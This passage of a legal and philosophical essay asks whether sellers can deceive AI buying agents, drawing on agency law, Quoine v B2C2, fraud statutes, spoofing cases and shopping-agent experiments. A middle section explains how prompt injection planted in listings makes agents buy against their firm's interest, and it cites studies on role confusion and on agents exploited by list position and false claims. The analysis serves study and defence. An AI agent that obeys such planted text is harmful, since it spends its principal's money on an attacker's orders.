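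Silence can still deceive when it leaves a false belief in place. *The Law of Deception* (Klass, 2018) defines deception as an act or omission that wrongfully causes a false belief. In one of its examples, the seller of a mobile home park tells the buyer that the septic system is in good condition. If the seller learns of problems before the sale closes, the law requires them to tell the buyer. Suppose that a sales manager at the selling firm discovers the false pump report while there is still time to cancel, and keeps quiet. If the buying firm's manager has seen the order and thinks that the pump is sound, the sales manager is knowingly leaving another person with a false belief, and the deception begins with that silence. If the buying firm's manager has seen nothing, they are ignorant of the problem but hold no false belief about the pump.

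### How the law joins an agent to its principal

The law can treat a principal as knowing something without showing that the principal was aware of it. In common-law countries, a firm generally counts as knowing what its agent learns while doing its business, if the fact matters to the task. If a clerk reads about a crack in a pump's casing and buys the pump anyway, the firm cannot argue that it didn't know because its directors never heard of the crack. Otherwise firms could avoid knowing inconvenient facts by letting only their staff learn them.

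This rule supports the first premise of the reply but gives little support to the second. It determines who bears the consequences of what the clerk knew, without implying that the directors themselves had thought about the casing. It also applies only if the clerk knew something. Software is not a legal person, and if it has no beliefs either, the rule has nothing to attribute to the firm.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, approved a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, which states may choose to enact. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the software did. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. The accompanying guide describes automated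 systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality" (UNCITRAL, 2025). In the pump sale, the false report is therefore the selling firm's act and the payment is the buying firm's. Under Article 10, the selling firm normally cannot escape a legal duty merely because it used software.

Article 7 covers what a system does, whereas a belief is something a system would have to acquire. The drafters considered a separate rule on states of mind. One suggestion was that a person's state of mind might show in the system's design and the circumstances in which the person used it. The drafters decided against a rule because legal requirements vary so much, and left the matter to judges. They also left the law of agency in place, but they had in mind a person who uses a system on someone else's behalf, not a system that is itself an agent with its own knowledge.

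Under Article 8, which states can leave out, a party cannot rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. If the buying agent had offered $70,000 for the pump, the seller could hardly have held the firm to it. But the manager set the agent up to pay $7,000 for a pump with a good report. The firm was surprised by the pump, not the agent's action, so Article 8 probably does not help.

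Firms could settle some of this by contract, for instance by agreeing that a statement made to either firm's software counts as a statement made to that firm. This would help establish who can sue, though it would not make anyone believe the statement. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard terms that build on the Model Law. The European Law Institute has not adopted it.

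### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal looked for the human mind behind a bargain between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also the main dealer on it. Its dealing program took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which lost access to those prices and stopped placing orders. By 19 April there were very few orders left to trade one cryptocurrency, ether, for another, bitcoin.

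Two customers, Pulsar and Yu Tomita, had been trading with borrowed ether. Because there were so few orders on the exchange, its software calculated that they might be unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when there were too few orders. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

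Quoine's main defence was mistake. At common law, one side's mistake makes a contract void only if the mistake concerns a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about it. Singapore also has a more flexible rule, which applies if the other side behaved unconscionably and should have known about the mistake. Both rules required somebody at B2C2 to have the relevant knowledge, but nobody there knew the trades were taking place.

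The majority looked to what Boonen, B2C2's programmer, had known, because both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. They considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the code until the programs made the contracts. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price, and had acted to exploit that. They found that he had not. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and had not considered customers trading with borrowed money. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the majority held that this showed only what he knew once the trades were over. B2C2 won on breach of contract but lost a separate claim for breach of trust.

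Jonathan Mance, dissenting, thought it artificial to ask what Boonen had foreseen while programming. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he found the answer in Boonen's email. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and he would have let Quoine undo the trades.

Most discussion of the case concerns B2C2's knowledge, but the customers are closer to the firm that bought the pump. Pulsar's co-founder testified that Pulsar had never contemplated trading at prices so far from the market. The Singapore Court of Appeal accepted that both customers had believed they were buying at something near the market price. The majority classed this belief as an assumption that the exchange would work properly, not a mistake about the terms of the contracts, so it did not undo the contracts. The customers' belief closely resembles the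 manager's belief that the agent buys sound goods. In both cases, people sincerely held a false belief that they had formed before the programs traded.

The majority also compared Quoine's failure to an outsider's lie. If an outsider lies to a buyer, and the seller neither knew about the lie nor took part in it, the sale stands. That reasoning would not protect the seller of the pump, whose own agent told the lie. It might protect the second firm in the resale chain, if copying a report in good faith does not count as taking part.

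Looking to the programmer's beliefs works badly when a buying agent is built on a language model. The company that trained the model knew nothing about this pump, and the manager, who wrote only some instructions and a spending limit, had no view on whether it was sound. The majority also confined its reasoning to deterministic programs, whereas a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

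Mance's approach is easier to transfer. The manager would have believed the pump was sound if they had read the report, so one could treat the manager as deceived whenever a reasonable person in that position would have been. This may be a fair rule for deciding who should keep the money, but it fails as an account of deception, because a letter lost in the post does not deceive the person it was sent to, even if they would have believed it.

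### When somebody loses money and nobody believed anything

Goldberg and his co-authors argue that this difference matters in law too. A fraud claim requires reliance, meaning that the victim received the false statement, believed it and acted on it. It is not enough that the statement caused the victim's loss. In *Rosen v. Spanierman*, an art dealer allegedly lied to a couple about who had painted a picture. The wife's mother paid the $15,000 bill as an anniversary present. She would not have paid it without the lie, but an American appeals court rejected her fraud claim because the dealer had not misled her, directly or through the couple.

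Goldberg and colleagues explain that a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue, is always a wrong to someone in particular. They compare fraud with a case in which a doctor allegedly treated a patient so carelessly that the patient needed a new kidney, which his father donated. The father lost a kidney, but the court held that the doctor had breached no duty to him. Fraud likewise violates a particular person's interest in making certain choices free of other people's misinformation. A liar does not defraud someone who suffers a loss because another person relied on the lie.

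On this account, the manager who saw only a receipt looks a lot like the mother who paid for the painting. The important difference is that the buying agent was acting for the firm, whereas the couple were buying for themselves and, as Goldberg and colleagues stress, not as the mother's agents. The law treats the buying agent's payment as the firm's own act, so one could argue that the firm did make a choice, through its software, and that the selling agent spoiled that choice by feeding the software a false report. This seems the best case for saying that the seller defrauded the firm. It stretches the idea of reliance, however, because the firm has acted on the report without believing it or, in any ordinary sense, receiving it.

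An English judge, Richard Seymour, accepted something similar in 2007 when he held that a lie told to a machine could make someone liable in deceit, in passages quoted by the law blog CYB3RCRIM3 (2007). The case concerned Fleetpro, which ran a scheme that gave airline pilots a discount on new Renault cars and ordered 217 vehicles over ten months, according to Out-Law's *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court*. A dealer's employee entered false claims that orders qualified for the discount, and nobody at Renault's importer consciously read them. The importer still recovered nothing for the deceit because, as the law professor Andrew Tettenborn explains, it could not prove that it would have sold the cars at a higher price, and the judge had no power to make Fleetpro hand over its profit.

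If the manager was not deceived, the firm can still sue for breach of contract, because the order described a sound pump. It might even recover more that way, since damages for fraud usually just return the buyer to its original financial position, which here means covering the $3,000 loss.

Damages for breach of contract usually give the buyer the value of what the seller promised, which on the firm's own valuations means

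$10,000 − $4,000 = $6,000.

Some consumer protection laws penalise a deceptive practice even if it misled no one. It is harder to sue for unjust enrichment, which means asking the seller to return a gain it has no right to keep. That claim failed in Quoine because the contracts were valid.

In the resale chain, each firm would have to sue the one that sold it the pump, back to the original seller. Each claim depends on whether the seller promised that the pump was sound and is able to pay. None requires proof that anyone lied, so the original seller would owe the same damages if its inspector had mixed up two records.

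## False statements, planted instructions and exploited code

A seller could use a false report to get the buying agent to pay $7,000 for the defective pump. The seller could also put an instruction to buy in the listing, or get the listing to the top of the search results because the agent tends to buy whatever comes first. Each of these methods could cost the firm the same $3,000. But on the standard definition, a seller deceives the agent only by giving it a false belief, and an agent can make a bad purchase without one.

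### Five acts in the pump market

| Act | What the seller does | False belief that might explain the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| False condition report | Reports a defective pump as sound | The pump is sound |
| Bluff about a rival bid | Invents another buyer who has offered $7,400 | Someone else will pay $7,400 |
| Page with two versions | Shows people the crack in the casing and shows agents a clean record | The pump is sound |
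| Planted instruction | Puts text in the listing that orders the agent to buy | The order comes from the firm |
| Listing placed first | Gets an accurate listing to the top of the results | Possibly none |

The test from the causal definition can sort these acts. If the agent would have refused to buy if it had known the truth on some point, a false belief explains the purchase. If it would have bought anyway, the act bypassed its beliefs on that point. With the false condition report, a false belief clearly explains the purchase, because an agent that knew about the defect would have declined.

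The agent also reads a clean record and pays when the page has two versions, but a manager who opens the same page before the sale learns about the crack and has no false belief about the pump. If the manager opens it afterwards, it will look as if the agent read about the crack and bought the pump anyway. It is very hard to argue that the seller deceived the manager, so if the seller deceived anyone, it was the agent.

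A website can show software a different page without deceiving it. Many sites supply programs with a plain list of data, which may be accurate. Fortune (2025) describes web pages with hidden text that AI agents read but people cannot see. Such text is a false report if it states that a faulty pump is sound, and a planted instruction if it tells the agent to pay.

The listing placed first may involve no false statement. Suppose two sellers offer working pumps, one for $7,000 at the top of the results and one for $6,600 below it. The agent reads both listings, so it has every fact it needs to choose the cheaper pump, but it buys the first and costs the firm an extra $400. The seller has exploited the software's tendency to choose the first result, much as some traders place bait orders to trigger a trading bot's fixed responses.

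### Bluffing about a rival bid

Suppose that the pump is sound this time, and that the buying agent knows this and has offered $6,500. The selling agent falsely replies that someone else has offered $7,400, and the buying agent raises its offer to $7,500. The pump is worth $10,000 to the buying agent's firm, so the firm still gains $2,500. The agent already wanted the pump, so the false belief explains the extra $1,000 but not the purchase.

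One defence of bluffing is that people who haggle do not expect the truth from each other. On this view, a bluff is like a bet in poker, and the bluffer does not ask to be believed. That might clear the bluffer of lying, but not of deception, which depends on what the other side ends up believing. If the buying agent pays more because it thinks there is a rival, it has a false belief, even if bluffing is customary.

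Shared expectations prevent deception only if they lead the listener to discount the claim. Economists use "cheap talk" to mean statements that anyone can make freely and the listener cannot check. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of cheap talk to markets where AI agents write the listings. Every seller wants to be chosen and makes whatever claim helps, so the claim gives buyers no information. A claim that only some sellers make still gives some information. Suppose 25 sellers in 100 have a rival bid and say so, and 25 of the other 75 pretend to have one. Half of the claims are then true, so a buyer who hears one should raise its estimate of the chance that the seller has a rival bid from 25% to 50%.

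The buying agent therefore needs to know roughly how common bluffing is. Language models learn from human text that includes plenty of haggling, so two agents probably both know that hagglers bluff. They may still differ in how much they do it. In the market that Tang and colleagues built, sellers running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ended up making 4.7 claims per Amazon listing that went beyond the evidence they had. Sellers running on four other models, with the same instructions, made at most 0.8. These claims were about products, not rival bids, but they suggest that a buying agent would have trouble knowing how much to discount a stranger's word. Two firms could avoid the problem by agreeing that their agents may rely on statements about a pump's condition but not on statements about other bidders.

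### A picked lock or a forged order

A planted instruction, also called prompt injection, is text placed where an AI agent will read it. The text makes the agent follow a command rather than giving it information. Suppose the pump's listing contains an instruction to buy it, and the agent obeys even after reading an inspection report that describes the defect. The planted text has not made the agent believe that the pump is sound, and no false belief about the pump explains the payment.

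On one view, the seller has done something like picking a lock rather than deceiving the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the technical grounds for this view. It explains that a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions to follow and data to read. The model receives one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. If the model has no representation of who wrote which part, it can obey the order to buy without being wrong about who wrote it.

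An older attack, SQL injection, works in a similar way. Someone enters a database command in a website field meant for ordinary data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Few people would say that the database had been deceived. David C warns against the comparison on practical grounds, because programmers can make a database keep commands and data fully apart, and this may never be possible with a language model. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider has induced to use its powers on the outsider's behalf. The name suggests that the program is mistaken about whom it is serving.

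On the other view, a planted instruction is like a forged order. Suppose a stranger phones a purchasing clerk, pretends to be the manager and tells the clerk to buy the pump. The stranger has deceived the clerk about who is giving the order, even without saying anything about the pump's condition. A seller's text could deceive a buying agent in the same way if the agent mistook it for an instruction from the firm.

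There is some evidence that language models can mistake planted text for their user's words. The text a model receives is labelled by source, such as the user or a web page. Developers train the model to follow the user's instructions but to treat web text only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes to read from a model's activations which source it assigns to a piece of text. They used the same neutral passages under every label, so the probes could learn only how the labels affect the activations. The probes showed that a model can represent web text as coming from the user despite its label. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, planted text succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

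A functional belief about the source would behave much like this. It would usually be right but sometimes wrong, and the agent's actions would vary with it. It would also make sense for a model to have one, because keeping track of who is speaking makes the next line of a conversation easier to predict. David C can still be right that nothing enforces the boundary, since a model's only safeguard could be an unreliable sense of who is speaking. But the figures from Ye and colleagues are a correlation, and some other feature of the planted text might cause both the confusion and the obedience. A few attempts also succeeded where the confusion was lowest, and those may be better described as picking a lock.

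OpenAI's own descriptions favour the comparison with a forged order. *Understanding prompt injections* describes a third party who "misleads the model". *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble the tricks that con artists play on employees, and that detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds and has to deal with customers' false claims. The Decoder, a technology news site, says it is misleading to compare these attacks with scams. A defender of the lock view could say that a clerk who learns that the caller is not the manager will stop, whereas an agent might carry on.

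A researcher could test for that difference by telling the buying agent, truthfully, that the seller wrote the order. If the agent then refuses to pay, its mistake about the source explains the original purchase, and the seller deceived it. If it still pays, its beliefs about the source made no difference. The seller can deceive the agent even when the label correctly identifies the source of the text, just as a caller can deceive a clerk who overlooks the unfamiliar number on the phone's display.

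The answer probably varies with the agent and the text. Some planted text also includes false statements, such as that somebody has approved a payment, and an agent that acts on one of these has an ordinary false belief. But on present evidence, many successful planted instructions seem to work as forged orders do, by giving the agent a false belief about who is speaking. Anyone who asks only whether the agent believed that the pump was sound will miss this.

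### Experiments on what sways buying agents

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested three of the five acts in a simulated market built at Microsoft: false statements, planted instructions and the advantage of coming first. AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's gain from a purchase was

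value × fit − price,

where fit was 1 if the business supplied everything and 0 if anything was missing. A customer who chose badly therefore lost the whole price, while the firm with the defective pump at least has something worth $4,000.

Some businesses made false statements, such as invented awards, made-up reviews or warnings about contamination at nearby restaurants. Others planted instructions in their descriptions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by either tactic. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, although a strongly worded planted instruction had some effect on Gemini. The older GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Planted instructions often led them to send all their payments to the manipulating business, and the two small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards or reviews.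 The strongly worded instruction included false allegations against competitors, so when it worked, it is unclear whether the agent obeyed the instruction or believed the allegations.

Nearly all the models were poor at waiting for a better offer. They accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. In some conditions Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time, although it had resisted both the lies and the commands. An agent that is hard to deceive may still be easy to exploit. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents settled for the first acceptable offer without really comparing. A buyer can do this without any false belief, because it can stop looking without thinking it has found the best deal.

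In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested only one of the five acts, placing a listing first. They showed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash eight products at a time, in two rows of four, and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. All three models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns.

The researchers fitted a formula that gives each product a score, with a higher score meaning a higher chance of selection. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row adds 1.224 to the score, and the price subtracts 1.623 times its logarithm. A product in the top row can therefore cost

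*e*<sup>1.224/1.623</sup> ≈ 2.1

times as much as it would in the bottom row and be chosen equally often. If the same were true of pumps, one priced at $7,000 in the top row would do as well as an identical one at about $3,300 below it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the factor was only about 1.17.

Agents might favour the top row because they believe the shop puts its best products there. That belief would be false if the seller had paid for the spot or the order was random. But when Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position, the effect hardly shrank, which looks more like a habit than a belief. The test is not conclusive, because telling agents to ignore the order is different from telling them it is random.

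Badges are harder to classify. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's 10% chance of selection to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. The researchers assigned the badges at random, so a badge gave no information about quality, and an agent that relied on one may well have believed something false. No seller in this study lied about a product. When an AI assistant rewrote one seller's description under instructions not to invent features, that product's market share still rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average.

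Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this kind of influence as a price difference, though mostly for older models. They offered a model two matched products, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. On GPT-4o, a recommendation by experts offset a 19.8% higher price, or about $1,400 on a $7,000 pump. A warning that only a few were left offset a 1.6% higher price.

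The experiment treated the sentences as true, so it did not test false reports. It does help show when a seller's words influence a model by changing its beliefs. A recommendation from "audio experts" was worth 19.8% of the price on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine, where a recommendation from relevant experts was worth 21.6%. GPT-4o was evidently treating the recommendation as evidence about the product, and a seller could exploit that with a false recommendation. The model also preferred a product that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" to one that 1 in 10 return, by a margin worth 22.3% of the price. Both descriptions state the same fact, so the wording swayed the model without giving it any false information.

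Buecheler and colleagues also found that coming first was worth at most 3.2% of the price on models that were highly sensitive to price, much less than the doubling that Allouah and colleagues estimated for two of their models. On two models that were largely insensitive to price, it was worth more than 80%. The two studies used different layouts and models, so neither study's estimates are a safe guide to another market.

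Tang and colleagues built a market with newer buyers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and studied false descriptions together with list order. Ten real software tools competed to answer questions about Amazon products, and another ten about Instagram accounts. The researchers first ran every tool on 360 questions per platform to learn which questions each could answer. The buyers saw only short descriptions of the tools, in a new random order each time. With the vendors' original descriptions, the buyers chose a tool that could answer the question for 87% to 89% of the Amazon questions.

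Agents for the sellers then rewrote the descriptions over 19 rounds. With four of the five seller models, the buyers did about as well as before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, the descriptions became nearly identical, and success on the Amazon questions fell to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. Across both platforms, the buyers now chose the first tool on 61% to 79% of the questions.

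A false belief and a bias together explain those choices. One of the tools was a database of seller contacts that could not answer any of the questions. Buyers chose it only in rounds when its description falsely presented it as a tool for product data, so the description made it look suitable. But nine other tools looked suitable too, and buyers chose among them by their order in the list. The buyers also had to choose a tool, whereas the firm's buying agent can decline to buy when every pump is listed as "sound".

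Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) came closest to testing a page with two versions in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*. They altered an online shop while agents running on five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, carried out 45 shopping tasks. In one test, a link the agent needed led to the wrong place. A person looking at the screen could not have seen this, but the agents also received a text version of the page that included the link's real destination. Agents on four of the models followed the link every time, even with rules against leaving the site, and those on GPT-4o did so 84% of the time. This is the opposite of the pump page case, because the agents had more accurate information than a person would have had and failed to use it.

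Shi and colleagues also tested a false statement about price by raising the total at checkout to 20% above the correct amount. When the agents had only a general warning about untrustworthy websites, every agent that reached checkout completed the purchase. The researchers then told the agents to check the total and stop if it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still went ahead 90% of the time and GPT-5.1 every time, although GPT-5.1 had ignored almost all of the shop's misleading pop-ups. When the total was 50% or 100% too high, GPT-5.1 went ahead much less often. It could evidently follow the instruction when it noticed an error, so it most likely accepted the 20% overcharge because it took the total to be correct.

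## How the law treats false statements made to machines

Decades before machines could bargain, criminal courts had to consider whether a machine can be deceived. Automatic barriers, cash machines and bank computers release something of value when they receive the right signal, and people soon found ways to fake it. If deception requires a false belief and machines have no beliefs, a charge of deceiving a cash machine should fail. England, Australia and Germany each closed this gap by statute, without deciding whether machines have minds. The United States has mostly relied on a more general test, based on how a lie affects the behaviour of whoever receives it.

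### England drops deception from the offence

English judges used to define deception much as philosophers do. In 1903 Henry Buckley described it as inducing someone to believe something false, when the deceiver knows or believes it is false. The Theft Act 1968 made it a crime to obtain property by deception, and under Buckley's definition, that offence required a victim who could believe something.

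*Davies v Flackett* (1973) concerned a driver who left an automatic car park without paying. Lawyers came to cite it for the rule that a machine cannot be deceived because it has no mind. The rule was not fully settled, since a published digest of the case adds that the answer may differ under the Theft Acts. In *Holmes v Governor of Brixton Prison* (2004), the High Court still treated the rule as the prevailing opinion. Holmes, who was awaiting extradition to Germany on suspicion of deception, argued that the evidence did not show an offence under English law.

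Prosecutors could often avoid the rule by charging theft, because the owner of a machine has not agreed to give its contents to someone who tricks it. This did not work when the machine supplied a service, because services cannot be stolen. In the pump sale, a criminal court applying the rule would have had to decide whether the buying agent has a mind, or look for a person at the firm who formed a false belief before the payment.

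The *Fraud Act 2006* replaced the deception offences in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Under section 2, a person commits fraud if they:

- dishonestly make a false representation
- know that it is, or might be, untrue or misleading
- intend by making it to gain something, or to cause someone else a loss or a risk of loss.

These conditions all concern the person who makes the statement. The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* add that the gain or loss does not have to take place, and that if someone misuses a credit card in a shop, it is "immaterial" whether the merchant is deceived.

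Even after the offence stopped depending on the victim's belief, it was still unclear whether typing a number into a machine counted as making a representation, because a representation is ordinarily made to somebody. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, acknowledged this uncertainty but thought the Act did not need a provision about it. The Act includes one anyway. Under section 2(5), a representation may count as made if someone submits it to a system or device "designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", whether or not a human is involved.

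The explanatory notes to the UK's Fraud Act 2006 give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. According to the notes, section 2(5), which covers false statements made to machines, is worded generally because a false statement sent by post may also never reach a human reader. It would be artificial, they explain, to treat that case differently from one in which the only recipient is software. Under section 2, someone who posts a false statement may therefore have committed fraud even if nobody opens the letter.

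If a sales manager reads the inspection record and then types "sound" into a listing for the defective pump, the offence is therefore complete once the listing reaches the buying agent, even if the agent doesn't believe it or buy the pump. Because of the words "might be", the offence also covers a seller who vouches for a pump without inspecting it, much as Carson's version of the standard definition does. If the manager thinks the pump is defective but it turns out to be sound, the statement is true and the manager has at most attempted fraud.

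### Australia and Germany

Australian legislators kept the word "deception" and widened its meaning. Under section 133.1 of the Commonwealth Criminal Code, deception includes conduct by a person that causes a computer, machine or electronic device to make a response that the person is not authorised to cause. The Code's main fraud offences protect the federal government, so a lie in a private trade would normally fall under state law. The Crimes Act of New South Wales has almost the same wording.

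This definition resembles the functional ones because it describes the machine only by its response, but it is broader than most of them because the conduct need not carry false information. Under this definition, someone who opens an electronic lock with a stolen code deceives the lock, although few philosophers would say so. The definition also easily covers a planted instruction, because the seller has no authority to give orders to the firm's agent. A court would therefore not need to decide whether the planted text works like a picked lock or a forged order.

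The false pump report is a harder case. The firm set up its agent to read sellers' reports and pay for pumps that sounded good, so the seller could argue that the agent responded as the firm had authorised. A court would probably reply that the firm authorised its agent to act only on honest reports. But then the outcome depends on whether the report was false after all, and the court has to infer a limit on authority that the firm may never have considered.

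Germany left its ordinary fraud offence alone. Section 263 of the German Criminal Code requires the offender to cause or maintain a mistake, and German lawyers understand this as a mistake in a human mind. In 1986 the legislature added a separate offence of computer fraud, section 263a. It punishes anyone who, intending an unlawful gain, damages another's property by influencing the result of a data-processing operation in one of these ways:

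- setting up the program incorrectly
- using incorrect or incomplete data
- using data without authority
- otherwise influencing the process without authority.

The offence requires an influence on the result of data processing in place of the victim's mistake, and the maximum sentence is five years, the same as for basic fraud. The pump sale seems to fit, since the report is incorrect data, the result of the processing is a payment, and the damage is $3,000 on the firm's own figures. If the manager had read the report and approved the order, prosecutors would charge ordinary fraud instead. Unlike the English offence, neither is complete without an actual loss.

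For the part of this offence that covers using data without authority, German courts generally ask whether the same conduct would have deceived a human employee in the machine's place. A thief who withdraws cash with a forged card commits computer fraud, because a bank clerk would have taken the thief for a customer with a right to the money. The test resembles Mance's in the Quoine case, but it works better here because courts use it only to decide which uses of a machine deserve the same punishment as fraud, without having to claim that the imaginary clerk was really deceived.

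The section also covers people who make no false statement. In 1994 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied it to a gambler who used illegally obtained knowledge of a slot machine's program to decide when to press a button. Everything the machine registered was accurate, in the sense that he did press the button at those moments.

### Materiality in the United States

American federal prosecutors usually charge a lie sent over the internet as wire fraud, which is a scheme to obtain money or property by false pretences using electronic communications. The Supreme Court held in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that the falsehood must be material, and in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) it assessed materiality by the effect on the recipient's likely or actual behaviour. A false statement that could not have changed what its recipient did is not material.

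Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for a painting company that won contracts to repair a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. The state required the company to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The company named one as its supplier, but that business only passed on invoices from the real suppliers. The painting was good, and Kousisis argued that the state had lost nothing. The Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions, because a person who obtains money through a material lie can be guilty without meaning to leave the victim poorer.

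In the pump example, then, wire fraud does not require the $3,000 loss. If the firm had paid $4,000, which is what the defective pump is worth to it, a lie that secured the sale could still be wire fraud.

Materiality is also different from reliance. As Goldberg and his co-authors explained, a private person who sues for fraud must show that they believed the false statement and acted on it. A prosecutor does not have to show this, because the crime is the scheme, even if it fails. The prosecutor must instead show materiality, meaning that the falsehood was capable of influencing its recipient. That test does not depend on the recipient having beliefs, so in principle it can apply to software. The next three cases all involve programs that responded to what a trader did.

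### Fake orders in the gold market

Fake orders, which traders call spoofing, are the nearest equivalent in financial markets to inventing a rival bidder. Suppose a trader wants to sell ten gold contracts, each for 100 ounces, at $1,801 an ounce, but nobody is bidding more than $1,800. The trader enters orders to buy 200 contracts at slightly lower prices, intending to cancel them. Other traders, many of them using automated programs, see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids to $1,801. The trader sells the ten contracts and cancels the 200. The fake orders have earned

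10 × 100 × $1 = $1,000

in a few seconds.

In *United States v. Smith*, decided in August 2025, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld fraud convictions for orders of this kind. Gregg Smith, a precious metals trader at JPMorgan, placed large orders on one side of the market that he did not intend to carry out, and smaller, genuine orders on the other.

Defendants in spoofing cases argue that they told no lie, because their orders were real and anybody could have accepted them before the trader cancelled them. But an order implies a willingness to trade. The implication is especially strong on American futures exchanges, because in 2010 Congress expressly prohibited bidding with the intent to cancel before the trade goes through. Anyone who reads an order there can therefore expect that the trader who placed it is following that rule.

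A program that raises its bid in response to a fake order has changed its behaviour because of a false signal, which is all that materiality requires. The prosecution does not have to prove what the program believed. In an earlier case, *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the same court upheld the convictions of Michael Coscia, a trader who had automated the deception as well. He commissioned software that placed and cancelled large orders within fractions of a second, and its designer testified that the orders were meant as a decoy. Only other programs could react at that speed, so if fraud required a human to believe each order was genuine, traders who spoofed this quickly would be the hardest to convict.

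### A loan against an inflated token

In Avraham Eisenberg's case, nobody made a clearly false statement. Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency platform that ran automatically on a blockchain. It had its own token, MNGO, and a contract whose value followed the token's price. Customers could borrow other cryptocurrencies against their holdings. In October 2022 Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of MNGO. The software then valued his holdings at far more than before and let him withdraw about $110 million, which, according to prosecutors, he never intended to repay.

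The Department of Justice charged him in January 2023 with wire fraud, commodities fraud and market manipulation, as WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) recounts. A jury convicted him on every count in 2024. In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, acquitted him of wire fraud and set aside the other convictions.

DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes passages from the ruling that explain the acquittal. Prosecutors had alleged two falsehoods. The first was an implied promise to repay, which they said Eisenberg made by using the platform's "borrow" function. Subramanian found no evidence that the function carried any obligation to repay. The platform had no terms of service, and he thought the button could just as well have been labeled "access collateral". The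 second was the impression that the collateral was valuable. Subramanian reasoned that Eisenberg had represented nothing untrue, because the platform "automatically measured the actual value of his collateral".

The second finding is more relevant to machines. A bank officer might have asked Eisenberg what his tokens were worth, and he would then have had to lie or explain himself. The software took the price from the market, and Eisenberg changed the actual price, like someone who warms a thermostat's sensor by hand. In the wide sense, he misled the platform, because it lent as if the tokens could really be sold for that much. But wire fraud, as Subramanian applied it, requires a false representation, and he found none.

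One can question that conclusion. The price was real in that it came from actual trades, but those trades were one man trading with himself. Offering collateral could imply that its price reflects genuine demand, just as placing an order implies a willingness to trade. Whether it does depends largely on the market's rules and customs, most of which Mango Markets had left unwritten. If a German court had asked whether the same conduct would have deceived a human lender, it might well have answered yes.

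Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail (2025) explain in *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal* that the court overturned the other convictions because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and the prosecution had not shown enough of a connection with New York to try him there. They add that the court found enough evidence of commodities fraud and manipulation, which can rest on a manipulative device without any false statement. The judge therefore found that the evidence could show that Eisenberg had manipulated the market but could not show that he had lied to the platform.

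The government has appealed against the acquittal, and the appeal appears to be pending. In a brief filed in December 2025, prosecutors argued that the word "borrow" itself conveys an intention to repay, and that the platform's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and maintain a minimum "health ratio" until they had repaid. They also compared the platform to the programs that banks use to approve loans. A person who types a false income into a bank's software has plainly made a false statement, and the software's lack of a mind is no defence. But the comparison helps the government only if Eisenberg also conveyed something false.

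### Eight bait transactions in twelve seconds

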